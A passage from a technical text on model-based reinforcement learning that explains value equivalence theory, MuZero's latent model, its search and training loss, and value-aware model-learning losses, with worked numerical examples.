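Under proper value equivalence, the model gives every policy in the set its true value function. The motionless model meets this condition too, with values of about 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B. The designer now chooses only the policies. Grimm and colleagues also show that a one-step test is enough. A model is properly value equivalent for a policy exactly when $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v_\pi = v_\pi$, so each policy needs testing only on its own value function. For one deterministic policy in the 10-state environment, this again gives 10 equations and leaves 350 numbers free.

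More than one model can satisfy this condition even when $\Pi$ contains all policies. In the three-state example, states 2 and 3 have the same value under every policy, so no policy's value depends on how the model divides probability between them. Ordinary value equivalence for all functions would require the model to divide it correctly, because some functions assign the two states different numbers, although no policy has such a function as its value function.

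The same reasoning lets a model leave out background detail that doesn't affect the value of any policy in $\Pi$. In the bridge example, the values of policies that respond only to cracks don't depend on the pattern's colour. A model in which the next colour is always blue is therefore properly value equivalent for these policies, and so is one in which it is always red. If $\Pi$ also contains a policy that crosses only when the pattern is blue, both models fail, because that policy's value depends on how often blue appears. The set of all policies includes such a policy, so to ignore the background, the designer has to leave out policies that react to it or give the agent a latent state that doesn't contain it.

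Value equivalence leaves less choice of model than Grimm and colleagues suggest when they expect several models to remain in general. Suppose that under every deterministic policy, each state offers another action whose value differs from that of the policy's action. Changing the policy's action in one state then shifts its value function in a direction that changes in other states can't reproduce. These shifts, one for each state, make the value functions varied enough to determine all the rewards and transition probabilities, so only the true model remains. Several models can therefore be exactly equivalent only if the choice of action makes no difference in some states or if some policies are left out of the set being considered.

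Near-equivalent models may still be plentiful. In a Four Rooms environment with 104 states, the same researchers trained 120 randomly initialised models for each of several orders of equivalence. At higher orders, the trained models differed more from one another, and more of them supported optimal planning. In one model trained for proper equivalence, the simulated agent moved diagonally across the grid, which the environment forbids. Training stopped after 500,000 updates rather than at exact equivalence, so some of the variation may come from models that are only approximately equivalent.

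### Which policies are enough for optimal planning

A model that gives every deterministic policy its true value also ranks these policies correctly. Every environment of this kind has a deterministic optimal policy, so any deterministic policy that is best in the model is also optimal in the environment. Equivalence for all deterministic policies is therefore enough for optimal planning. In the 10-state environment, excluding policies that randomise reduces an infinite set to $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576 policies. Without further information about the environment, omitting any of them would lose this guarantee, because the omitted policy might be the only optimal one.

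The condition for deterministic policies is weaker than the condition for all policies. Grimm and colleagues show this with an environment of three states and two actions, and the following variant works the same way. A robot stands in a hallway. If it goes left, it reaches a charger, where it stays and receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it goes right, it bumps into a wall and stays in the hallway. In the model, going right instead leads to a side room, and either action there leads back to the hallway.

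A deterministic policy makes the same choice every time it reaches the hallway. If it goes left, the model's error about going right doesn't affect the policy's values. If it goes right, the robot never reaches the charger, so the hallway and the side room are worth 0 in both the environment and the model. Every deterministic policy therefore has the same values in the model as in the environment. But a policy that chooses left or right with equal probability may go right several times before it goes left, and each detour takes an extra step in the model. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the hallway is worth about 8.18 under this policy in the environment and about 7.56 in the model.

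The extra freedom can be useful when capacity is limited. In Four Rooms, Grimm and colleagues compared models trained on deterministic policies with models trained on randomising ones, while restricting the transition matrices more and more tightly. As capacity fell, the models trained on deterministic policies led to better plans than the others. But an agent can't train on every deterministic policy in a realistic environment. Grimm and colleagues relate MuZero's loss to proper equivalence for a single policy.

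### Bisimulation and observation prediction

Researchers had ways of ignoring irrelevant detail long before value equivalence. Bisimulation, a notion from computer science, groups states together if, for each action, they give the same immediate reward and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. A model built on these groups still has to predict the reward at each step and the next group, but it doesn't have to predict pixels.

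Value equivalence doesn't require this step-by-step accuracy. The model in which nothing moves gives A and B their correct values, but it doesn't meet bisimulation's standard, because at the first step it predicts a reward of 0.526 instead of 1. On the bridge, bisimulation can merge the two colours, because the colour affects neither the reward nor the chance of a crack. A model trained to predict full observations must also predict the colour correctly.

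| Criterion | What has to be right | Can the model ignore the bridge's colours? | Does the motionless model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| observation prediction | every next observation | no | no |
| bisimulation | each reward and the next group of states | yes | no |
| proper value equivalence | values of the chosen policies | yes, if no chosen policy reacts to them | yes |

Grimm and colleagues add that bisimulation determines which states an agent should represent as the same, while proper equivalence determines which model to learn once a representation is in place. Researchers can therefore combine them.

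A model with accurate groups and rewards can evaluate any policy that acts on the groups, and its transition probabilities remain valid if the reward changes to another function of the same groups. A value-equivalent model guarantees neither, because its transitions may be right only in combination with particular values. For example, the diagonal moves in Four Rooms may no longer balance out if the reward moves to another square. Correct values are also not enough for someone who wants to inspect a rollout to see where the agent will go.

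### Approximate value equivalence

Exact equality is too much to ask of a model learned from data. Grimm, Barreto and Singh, in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, published in 2022, replace it with a tolerance $\epsilon$. A model is approximately value equivalent of order $k$ if

$$\max_s \left|\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v(s) - \mathcal{T}_\pi^k v(s)\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

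Before this work, the only useful performance guarantee in the theory was for models with exact proper equivalence for all deterministic policies. The tolerance makes it possible to bound the loss for other models, first by bounding how far the model's values can be from the true ones. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains the true value function of each policy in $\Pi$, then

$$\max_s \left|\tilde v_\pi(s) - v_\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

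If the model's value for every policy is within some bound of the true value, then the policy that is best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice that bound. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and one-step updates that are off by at most 0.1, each policy's value is off by at most $0.1/(1 - 0.9) = 1$, so planning with the model loses at most 2 in value.

A higher order $k$ doesn't improve the guarantee for a model known only to be accurate over one step. The factor $1/(1-\gamma^k)$ does fall, from 10 at $k=1$ to about 1.5 at $k=10$ when $\gamma=0.9$. But an error of $\epsilon$ in each one-step update can grow to $\epsilon(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ over $k$ steps, so the bound is $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for every $k$. A higher order does help if errors cancel across the steps.

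A model that is exactly right about a few functions is also right about all their weighted sums, but small errors can grow when the functions are combined. If the model's error on each function is at most $\epsilon$, its error on a sum whose weights add up to 1 can be as large as $c\,\epsilon$, where $c$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For an average of $v_1$ and $v_2$, $c$ is 1, so the error does not grow. For $3v_1 - 2v_2$, $c$ is 5. A set of functions can therefore span everything a planner needs and still give a weak guarantee if the planner's value functions combine them with large positive and negative weights.

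If a function outside the span differs from some member of $\mathcal{V}$ by at most $\beta$ in every state, the error in its update is at most $\epsilon + 2\gamma^k\beta$, because each of the two operators multiplies the difference by at most $\gamma^k$. Designers therefore have a reason to choose functions close to those the planner will use, rather than merely independent ones.

Requiring a model to be accurate for more functions does not always improve planning. Grimm and colleagues report experiments in which an agent with little capacity planned better with a model that was accurate for a small set of functions than with one that was less accurate for a larger set. Adding functions can only strengthen the guarantee under exact equivalence, but with limited capacity it can also raise the error on the functions that matter most.

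The tolerance is a maximum over all states, including those that are rare in the data, so a low average loss on recorded transitions doesn't show that a model meets it. As with likelihood training, the data also have to cover the optimal policy and the policy that planning selects.

### Value-equivalent sampling

The definitions so far take the policies, the functions and the tolerance as given, and they don't cover how an agent should explore to find an acceptable model. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, treat exploration and the choice of model together. They start from posterior sampling, in which an agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments. For each episode, the agent draws one environment from this distribution, follows the policy that would be optimal there, and then updates the distribution based on what happened.

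An agent that uses posterior sampling keeps exploring to identify the whole environment, even the parts that hardly affect reward. Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate this with an environment made of $N$ smaller problems that run side by side. Each action applies to all of them, and the reward in the $n$th problem is at most $1/n$. An agent could do reasonably well by learning only the first few, but with posterior sampling it continues to explore them all. However, ignoring the later problems could lose a substantial share of the reward. If there are 1,000 problems and each can reach its limit, the first 100 account for at most 5.19 of a possible 7.49 per step.

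Their alternative treats the model as a compressed copy of the environment, in the same sense that a small image file is a compressed copy of a photograph. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies such compression, defines the smallest amount of information that has to be kept for a given loss of fidelity:

$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \inf_{Z:\ \mathbb{E}[d(X,Z)] \le D} I(X;Z).$$

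Here $X$ is the true environment, about which the agent is uncertain, and $Z$ is the simplified one. $I(X;Z)$ measures how much information $Z$ carries about $X$, and $d(X,Z)$ is the loss from using $Z$ in place of $X$. Arumugam and Van Roy base this loss on approximate value equivalence, so discarding a detail adds to the loss only if doing so changes the relevant Bellman updates. In each episode, the agent computes a compression from its current beliefs and aims to learn the simplified environment instead of the full one.

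The tolerated error is an average over the agent's beliefs, whereas approximate value equivalence limits the largest error in any state for one particular model. The guarantee therefore bounds the Bayesian regret, which is the total reward the agent can expect to lose over all its episodes compared with an optimal policy, averaged over the environments it initially considered possible. A designer can fix the acceptable shortfall and have the agent look for the simplest model that achieves it, or fix the agent's capacity and have it look for the best model within that limit. The result holds for any problem whose episodes have a fixed maximum length, even one with infinitely many states.

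Because the compression starts from the agent's beliefs, the details it discards depend on what the agent already thinks possible. An average also gives little weight to an environment that the agent considers very unlikely, even if ignoring a detail there would cause high regret. The bound on average regret therefore does not guarantee low regret in the particular environment the agent is in.

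## MuZero: a latent model trained on rewards, values and policies

MuZero came before most of this theory. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, had reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by searching through possible moves, but its search needed a simulator of the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a learned latent model, trained to predict only rewards, values and the actions that the search favors. They already used the term "value equivalence" for models in which a trajectory earns the same total reward as in the real environment.

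### Earlier networks that planned in invented models

Several neural networks before MuZero planned in a model that need not resemble the environment. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) built the planning calculation into the network itself. One layer adds rewards to the discounted values of neighbouring squares on a map, once for each action, and the next layer keeps the highest result. The network repeats these two layers, and each pass amounts to a Bellman update that picks the best action. Training adjusts the network's internal rewards and transitions until the resulting actions are good, so these rewards and transitions need not match the environment's.

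*The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that works without the map. It encodes an observation, takes several internal steps and adds up the internal rewards. Training moves this total towards the return observed in the real environment. Each internal step can represent any number of real steps. The predictron does not model actions, so it can only evaluate a fixed policy.

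*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) added actions, so that each step of the model corresponds to a choice the agent could make in the environment. The model predicts the reward and the value of the next abstract state, and the agent looks a few steps ahead along the most promising choices. Schrittwieser and colleagues call this network perhaps the closest precursor of MuZero. Unlike the earlier network, MuZero predicts a policy and uses it to guide a larger search.

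### The three functions

Write $h_t$ for the agent's history up to time $t$, $a_{t+1}$ for the action it takes next and $r_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows. MuZero's model consists of three functions, all neural networks:

$$z_t^0 = \phi(h_t), \qquad (\hat r_t^k,\, z_t^k) = g(z_t^{k-1}, a_{t+k}), \qquad (\hat p_t^k,\, \hat v_t^k) = f(z_t^k).$$

The representation function $\phi$ encodes the history as a latent state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a value and a policy, which gives a probability for each action. The subscript is the real time step at which the model starts, and the superscript is the number of imagined steps since then.

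For Atari games, MuZero takes the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions as input. The latent state has 9,216 numbers, about 1 percent of the number of colour values in those frames. The dynamics function is deterministic, so a given latent state and action always lead to the same next latent state, even if the environment is random.

### The search

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. Each simulation starts at the root, $z_t^0$, and follows the action with the highest score at each node until it reaches an action that no earlier simulation has tried. MuZero then calls the dynamics function and the prediction function once each and adds the new latent state to the tree. It combines the new state's predicted value with the predicted rewards along the path and uses the result to update the average value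 of every action on that path.

The score of action $a$ in latent state $z$ is

$$Q(z,a) + P(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(z,b) + c_2 + 1}{c_2}\right).$$

$Q$ is the action's average value so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and starts at 0 for an untried action. $N$ is the number of times the search has chosen the action. $P$ is the policy prior, the probability the prediction function gives to the action. With the published constants, $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$, the large bracket stays between 1.25 and 1.30 for searches of up to 800 simulations, so the second term favours actions with a high prior and few visits.

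Suppose the search starts from a worn pump, and the rescaled value of running it stays at 0.4. If the prior for repairing is 0.1, the search first tries repair on its 26th simulation, but if the prior is 0.01, it doesn't try repair even in 800 simulations. The prior therefore determines which of the model's predictions the search uses. In board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues added random noise to the prior during training, which makes the search more likely to try moves it would otherwise neglect.

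The search returns a policy $\pi_t$ and a value $\nu_t$. Each action's probability under $\pi_t$ depends on how often the search chose that action at the root, and $\nu_t$ is the average result at the root. The agent draws its next action from $\pi_t$. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

MuZero plays without being given the rules, except that the environment supplies the legal moves in the current position. Deeper in the tree it has no such help, and the search can consider illegal moves or continue past the end of a game. The model therefore has to learn to give illegal moves a low probability and to keep the value constant once a game is over.

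### One training segment, from observation to loss

To train the model, MuZero picks a moment $t$ in a recorded game, encodes the history up to then and feeds in the next $K$ actions from the record. It doesn't encode any later observation as the model advances. The loss for the segment is

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^r(r_{t+k}, \hat r_t^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell^v(G_{t+k}, \hat v_t^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat p_t^k) + c\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

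where the last term discourages large parameters. The target for each reward is the reward in the record. The target for each policy is the search policy from that moment of the game. The target for each value combines $n$ real rewards with a later search value:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}.$$

Schrittwieser and colleagues used $K = 5$ throughout. For Atari, they used $n = 10$. For board games, they used the game's final result as the value target and left out the reward term.

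A segment with $K = 3$ and $n = 2$ shows the steps. The agent sees a worn pump and repairs it, then runs it twice. The pump is still good after the first run and worn after the second. The agent then repairs it again and runs it once more without wear. The rewards are −5, 10, 10, −5 and 10. Suppose the searches at the time gave a value of 75 to a good pump and 62 to a worn one. The first value target is then

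$$-5 + 0.9 \times 10 + 0.81 \times 75 = 64.75.$$

The model receives the first observation and the actions repair, run and run. Its predictions, with the target after each slash, might be:

| Imagined steps | Action fed in | Reward | Value | Probability of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 63 / 64.75 | 0.6 / 0.9 |
| 1 | repair | −4 / −5 | 70 / 69.22 | 0.05 / 0 |
| 2 | run | 9 / 10 | 68 / 66.25 | 0.2 / 0 |
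| 3 | run | 8 / 10 | 67 / 64.75 | 0.3 / 0.9 |

With squared errors, the rewards add 6 to the loss and the values add 11.80. The policy term is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the predicted probabilities, weighted by the search policy. It adds 1.94, so the loss is 19.74 before the penalty on large parameters. Schrittwieser and colleagues used squared errors for values in board games. For values in Atari, they instead used a cross-entropy over 601 levels, because squared errors were less stable when scores varied widely.

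Training then propagates the errors backwards through the segment. For example, it uses the value error after the third imagined step to adjust the prediction function, the dynamics function applied at all three steps, and the representation function that encoded the first observation.

Some of the loss comes from chance. If the pump had survived the second run, the value target after one imagined step would have been 79.75 instead of 69.22. The model cannot predict from the first observation when the pump will wear out, and its deterministic dynamics function produces one latent state for both outcomes. Its best prediction here is therefore the average, although with some losses of this kind, randomness can give a wrong model a lower loss than the true one.

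### What the latent state has to match

The table has no column for the latent state because no term in the loss gives it a target. After the repair, the agent made a new observation, which the representation function can encode as $z_{t+1}^0$. The model's prediction for the same moment is $z_t^1$. The loss requires only that the policies, values and rewards predicted from both vectors be right. It never compares the vectors with each other, with the true state or with a picture of the pump.

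A MuZero-style model learns how latent states follow one another only because it has to predict rewards, values and policies several steps ahead. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) lists this implicit learning of the dynamics among the defining traits of such methods. Two situations with the same future rewards, values and policies can share a latent state, however different they look. The model can also give one situation two very different latent states. For example, $z_t^1$, predicted one step ahead from time $t$, can be far from $z_{t+1}^0$, encoded from the observation at $t+1$, even though both describe the same pump at the same time. Some later systems add a loss that pulls such pairs together.

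The training segment also contains only the actions that the agent took, so it has no observed reward to compare with the prediction for running the worn pump at time $t$. That prediction still affected the search that produced the policy target of 0.9 for repair, so this target depends partly on predictions that weren't checked against the segment.

### Reanalysis of old data

The search policies and values in the record come from an older version of the model. In a variant called MuZero Reanalyze, Schrittwieser and colleagues reran the search on old positions with the latest parameters and used the new search policy as the target in 80 percent of updates. They also used a recent copy of the network to compute the later value in each value target. This let them draw an average of 2 training samples per recorded state, compared with 0.1 in the standard version. They reduced the weight of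 the value term to a quarter to keep the value function from overfitting the old data.

In the pump segment, reanalysis could replace the values of 75 and 62 and the search probability of 0.9. The actions and rewards would stay the same, so the data still wouldn't include the outcome of running a worn pump at time $t$.

### Results and successors

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, where it used a smaller network for each position. In the Atari results, 0 percent is the score of random play and 100 percent is the score of a human tester. MuZero's median score across 57 games was 2,041 percent. The best earlier method, the model-free R2D2, had a median of 1,921 percent after training on almost twice as many frames. With only 200 million frames per game, MuZero Reanalyze reached a median of 731 percent, and the best model-free method in that comparison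 reached 431 percent.

Despite these medians, MuZero failed completely in some games. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human score was 4,753, and did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the learned model in longer searches than those used in training. In Go, MuZero played as well as AlphaZero did with the true rules, even when both searched for 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. The model was therefore still useful well beyond the five steps of its training segments, at least in positions that strong players reach. In Atari, longer searches helped less, and scores levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the Atari models were less accurate.

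In Ms. Pacman, the MuZero paper replaced MuZero's loss and search with ordinary model-free value learning but kept the network size and the amount of training the same. The model-free version learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. Because this comparison changed both the search and the loss, it can't show how much MuZero gains from not predicting observations.

Later researchers adapted MuZero to smaller amounts of data, fixed data sets, random environments and complex sets of actions, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Several projects from 2025 and 2026 keep the search over latent states but change the model. ScaleZero, from *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), extends UniZero, a transformer-based successor to MuZero, to many tasks at once. It routes inputs through different groups of parameters so that the tasks interfere less with each other. COMET,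 from *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), divides the latent state into separate slots for objects. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) applies a MuZero-style search to high-level decisions that each take a variable number of steps.

### What planning contributes

MuZero uses its search to compute policy targets, to choose the actions that produce training data, and to choose actions after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested these uses separately in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020). They used eight tasks: three games in the style of Pac-Man and Atari, three simulated control problems, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9 × 9 board. They scaled scores so that an untrained policy was at 0 percent and the full MuZero was at 100 percent.

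| Where MuZero uses the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| nowhere; policy targets come from one-step lookahead | 46.7 |
| policy targets only | 68.5 |
| choosing actions during training only | 66.7 |
| policy targets and actions during training | 90.3 |
| all of these and actions after training | 100 |

So most of the benefit of search came during training, from better targets and better data. Search after training added less than 10 points to the median, though it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a control task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing upright. By the end of training, the policy had learned much of what search could find.

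Search trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per move, the median score fell by 4.7 points relative to the usual search, possibly because model errors accumulated. They then replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which raised the median by only about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but there the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

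Planning with the true simulator improves play so little that errors in the dynamics function can't be the main limit on these agents. Another experiment points to the value function. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, trying each one once and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the learned policy without search, probably because values were least accurate after actions the policy rarely chose. The normal search performs well partly because the prior keeps it away from those actions.

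Search also did little to help agents in unfamiliar environments. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Planning with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Planning with the true simulator helped more, but the agents still did far worse than they would have if trained directly on the new mazes.

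They repeated some of the experiments with a model that also had to reconstruct observations. This model was slightly more accurate, but the pattern of results didn't change. Leaving out reconstruction therefore did little harm on these tasks, and there is no sign that it explains MuZero's success. The tasks were mostly deterministic and mostly showed the agent the full state, and each agent had to learn only one of them. They included few random or distracting observations, which is where a value-based model should have the largest advantage.

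### How the loss bounds the proper-value-equivalence error

In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm and colleagues connect MuZero's loss to their theory. They start from an inequality that holds for any policy $\pi$, any function $v$ and any numbers of steps $k$ and $n$:

$$\big\|v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v_\pi\big\|_\infty \le (\gamma^k + \gamma^n)\,\big\|v_\pi - v\big\|_\infty + \big\|\mathcal{T}_\pi^n v - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v\big\|_\infty,$$

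where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value over all states. The left-hand side is zero exactly when the model is properly value equivalent for $\pi$. The first error term on the right measures how far the agent's value estimate $v$ is from the true value function. The second compares $n$ updates in the real environment with $k$ updates in the model, both starting from $v$.

The proof compares the true value function $v_\pi$ with the model's update of it through two intermediate functions: the result of $n$ real updates of $v$ and the result of $k$ model updates of $v$. The true value function is within $\gamma^n \|v_\pi - v\|_\infty$ of the first, because $n$ real updates multiply the error in $v$ by at most $\gamma^n$. Similarly, the model's updates of $v$ and $v_\pi$ differ by at most $\gamma^k \|v_\pi - v\|_\infty$. The distance between the two intermediate functions is the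 second error term, and adding the three distances gives the bound.

MuZero's training reduces both terms. At $k=0$, before any imagined step, the value loss compares $v$ with $n$-step returns from the environment, which keeps the first term small. After $K$ imagined steps, the value target looks a further $n$ steps ahead. Together with the reward losses, it therefore compares $K$ steps in the model with $K+n$ steps in the environment. Write $\ell(s)$ for a simplified MuZero loss on segments that start in $s$, and $\mu_\pi$ for the share of time that $\pi$ spends in each state in the long run. Grimm and colleagues derive

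$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi}\left[\big(v_\pi(s) - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi(s)\big)^2\right] \le ab\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi}[\ell(s)], \qquad a = \gamma^K\,\frac{g + \gamma^n}{1-\gamma^n}, \qquad b = a + K + 2.$$

Here $g$ is a constant from one of the assumptions. The step to $ab$ requires $a \ge 1$, which holds in MuZero's Atari settings.

The simplified loss has only squared errors for rewards and values, so it leaves out the policy term and the cross-entropy over value levels. The derivation also treats the search's value as equal to the network's own estimate $v$. It assumes that the largest error in $v$ is less than $g$ times the typical error over the states that $\pi$ visits. A value function that is accurate on common states but badly wrong on a rare state requires a very large $g$. The derivation also assumes that all the data come from one fixed policy.

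Even under these assumptions, the bound is loose. With MuZero's Atari settings of $\gamma = 0.997$, $K = 5$ and $n = 10$, and with $g$ near its minimum of 1, the factor $ab$ is about 4,760. An average loss of 0.01 then guarantees only that the mean squared error is below about 48. In a random environment the loss can't reach zero, because even perfect average predictions miss the individual outcomes. The inequality therefore shows that a model with zero loss would be properly value equivalent for $\pi$, but not that reducing the loss always brings a model closer to equivalence.

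The policy $\pi$ in the bound is the behaviour policy, which for MuZero is the policy produced by its search. MuZero keeps up to a million recent games in memory, so its training data come from a series of such policies, and the condition of one fixed policy holds only roughly. Optimal planning is guaranteed only if the model gives the right values for all deterministic policies, but the bound covers just one policy, weighted by how often that policy visits each state.

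MuZero's loss is stricter than the bound implies in one respect. The dynamics function receives each action and has to predict what followed it, so an overestimate for one action can't offset an underestimate for another, as it can when predictions are averaged over the policy's actions. With enough data, MuZero can learn what happens if the agent takes a particular action and then continues with the behaviour policy. But the loss contains no reward or value target for actions that this policy never takes. Grimm and colleagues responded by adding the values of stored earlier policies to MuZero's loss, and *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) examined how accurately trained models evaluate policies other than their own.

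## Value-aware training losses and when they select a wrong model

Value equivalence defines which models are acceptable for planning, but an agent must still learn one from data. A value-aware loss measures a model's error by its effect on predicted value. *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski, 2017) proposed such a loss before MuZero or the theory of value equivalence existed. It argues that fitting the whole distribution of next states is overkill because it ignores both the structure of the decision problem and the algorithm that will solve it.

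### Guarding against the worst value function

Before training, nobody knows which value functions the planner will use. Farahmand and colleagues therefore choose a class $\mathcal{V}$ of candidates and judge the model by the candidate on which it does worst. Write $p$ for the true transition probabilities, $\hat p$ for the model's, and $\mu$ for the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. Value-aware model learning minimises

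$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{V}}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[\sup_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \left|\sum_{s'} \big(\hat p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, v(s')\right|^2\right],$$

where the supremum is the largest value that any function in the class produces. The inner sum is the error in the expected value of the next state, which also appears in the simulation lemma.

As with value equivalence, the choice of functions determines which details the model can get wrong without penalty. On the bridge, it can predict any background colour as long as no function in $\mathcal{V}$ depends on colour. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function with values between $-B$ and $B$, the supremum is $B^2$ times the square of the summed absolute differences between the two distributions, so the loss penalises any difference between them.

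A common intermediate choice is the class of functions that change by at most $C$ per unit of distance between states. For this class, the penalty at each state-action pair is $C^2 W^2$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) showed that minimising the value-aware loss for this class is equivalent to minimising the Wasserstein distance. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a smaller class, the Wasserstein expression is only an upper bound on the penalty. A designer who uses it still has to decide which details matter, by choosing how to measure distance between states. If that measure puts the two background colours far apart,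 the loss penalises a model for confusing them.

### Using the current value estimate

Finding the worst function is manageable when $\mathcal{V}$ consists of weighted sums of fixed features, but hard when it consists of neural networks. It is also overcautious, because an agent gradually learns which value functions are plausible. In 2018 Farahmand introduced an iterative version that replaces the supremum with the agent's current estimate $v_i$:

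$$\mathcal{L}_{v_i}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[\left|\sum_{s'} \big(\hat p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, v_i(s')\right|^2\right].$$

The agent fits a model for $v_i$, uses that model's Bellman operator to compute a new estimate $v_{i+1}$, and then refits the model for $v_{i+1}$. If the rewards are correct and the loss is zero, the update is exactly the one the real environment would give.

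Fitting a model to a single value function leaves most of the transition probabilities undetermined. A model that is perfect for $v_i$ can therefore be badly wrong for $v_{i+1}$, so the agent has to keep refitting it.

The true probabilities in the formula are unknown, so in practice the loss compares the model's expected value with the value of the next state in the record:

$$\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal{D}} \left|\sum_{\hat s'} \hat p(\hat s' \mid s,a)\, v_i(\hat s') - v_i(s')\right|^2.$$

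A single recorded outcome is a noisy substitute for an average, but the noise adds the same expected amount to every model's loss, so it doesn't change which model is best.

### Weighting errors by the value gradient

Farahmand proved error bounds for the iterative version but didn't test whether they were enough to make it work well in practice. In *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) found that this version could fail with neural networks. An agent trains its value function on states it has visited, so its value estimates elsewhere are more or less arbitrary. The model can therefore get a small loss by predicting a state far outside the data whose estimated value happens to match that of the real next state, even though the prediction is meaningless. When the agent updates its value function, the match disappears, and further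 training may not be able to correct the model.

The researchers demonstrated the problem on a pendulum that has to swing upright. They trained models on a series of value estimates in turn, taking the estimates from a model-free agent so that the model could not influence the value function. A linear model remained stable under the iterative loss. A small neural network fitted the first value function well but settled on predictions outside the states the pendulum can reach, and its error grew rapidly after the value function changed.

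Their remedy evaluates the value function only near real data. Suppose the model predicts a single next state $f(s,a)$, close to the real next state $s'$. The difference in value is then approximately the gradient of $v$ at $s'$, which measures how fast the value changes along each coordinate, multiplied by the prediction error:

$$v(f(s,a)) - v(s') \approx \nabla v(s')^\top \big(f(s,a) - s'\big).$$

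Squaring this gives a loss that never uses the value of an invented state. But errors in different coordinates can still cancel. If the gradient is (3, 1) and the prediction is off by (1, −3), the product is 3 − 3 = 0, and an error a hundred times larger in the same direction also gives 0. Voelcker and colleagues therefore use an upper bound that squares each coordinate's contribution separately. Apart from a constant factor, it is

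$$\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal{D}}\ \sum_{d} \left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial s_d}(s')\right)^2 \big(f_d(s,a) - s'_d\big)^2.$$

In the example this gives 9 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 18. This loss is squared error with a weight for each coordinate of each data point, and the weight is large where the value function is steep. Only the real next state gives the lowest loss, unless some weight is zero.

The loss is stable, but it rejects models whose errors cancel in value, even though value equivalence would accept them. This makes it closer to weighted prediction than to the original idea, though it still demands less accuracy in coordinates that barely affect value.

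The weighted loss helped most where the argument for decision-aware models predicts an advantage. Voelcker and colleagues tested it in a background planner for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With large networks, it did no better than likelihood training. With much smaller networks, agents that used likelihood training couldn't keep the robot upright even briefly, while those that used the weighted loss performed almost as well as with large ones. The weighted loss also did much better than likelihood training when the observations included 15 irrelevant numbers with complicated dynamics of their own. With 20 irrelevant numbers, neither method reliably kept the robot upright. Voelcker and colleagues attribute this to the value function, which couldn't learn from the available data which inputs mattered.

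### One family for three losses

The iterative loss compares the model's prediction with the value of the next real state, while MuZero's value loss uses a target built from later rewards. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, put both into one family with two settings. The model runs for $m$ steps, and the target looks $b$ steps further ahead in the real environment:

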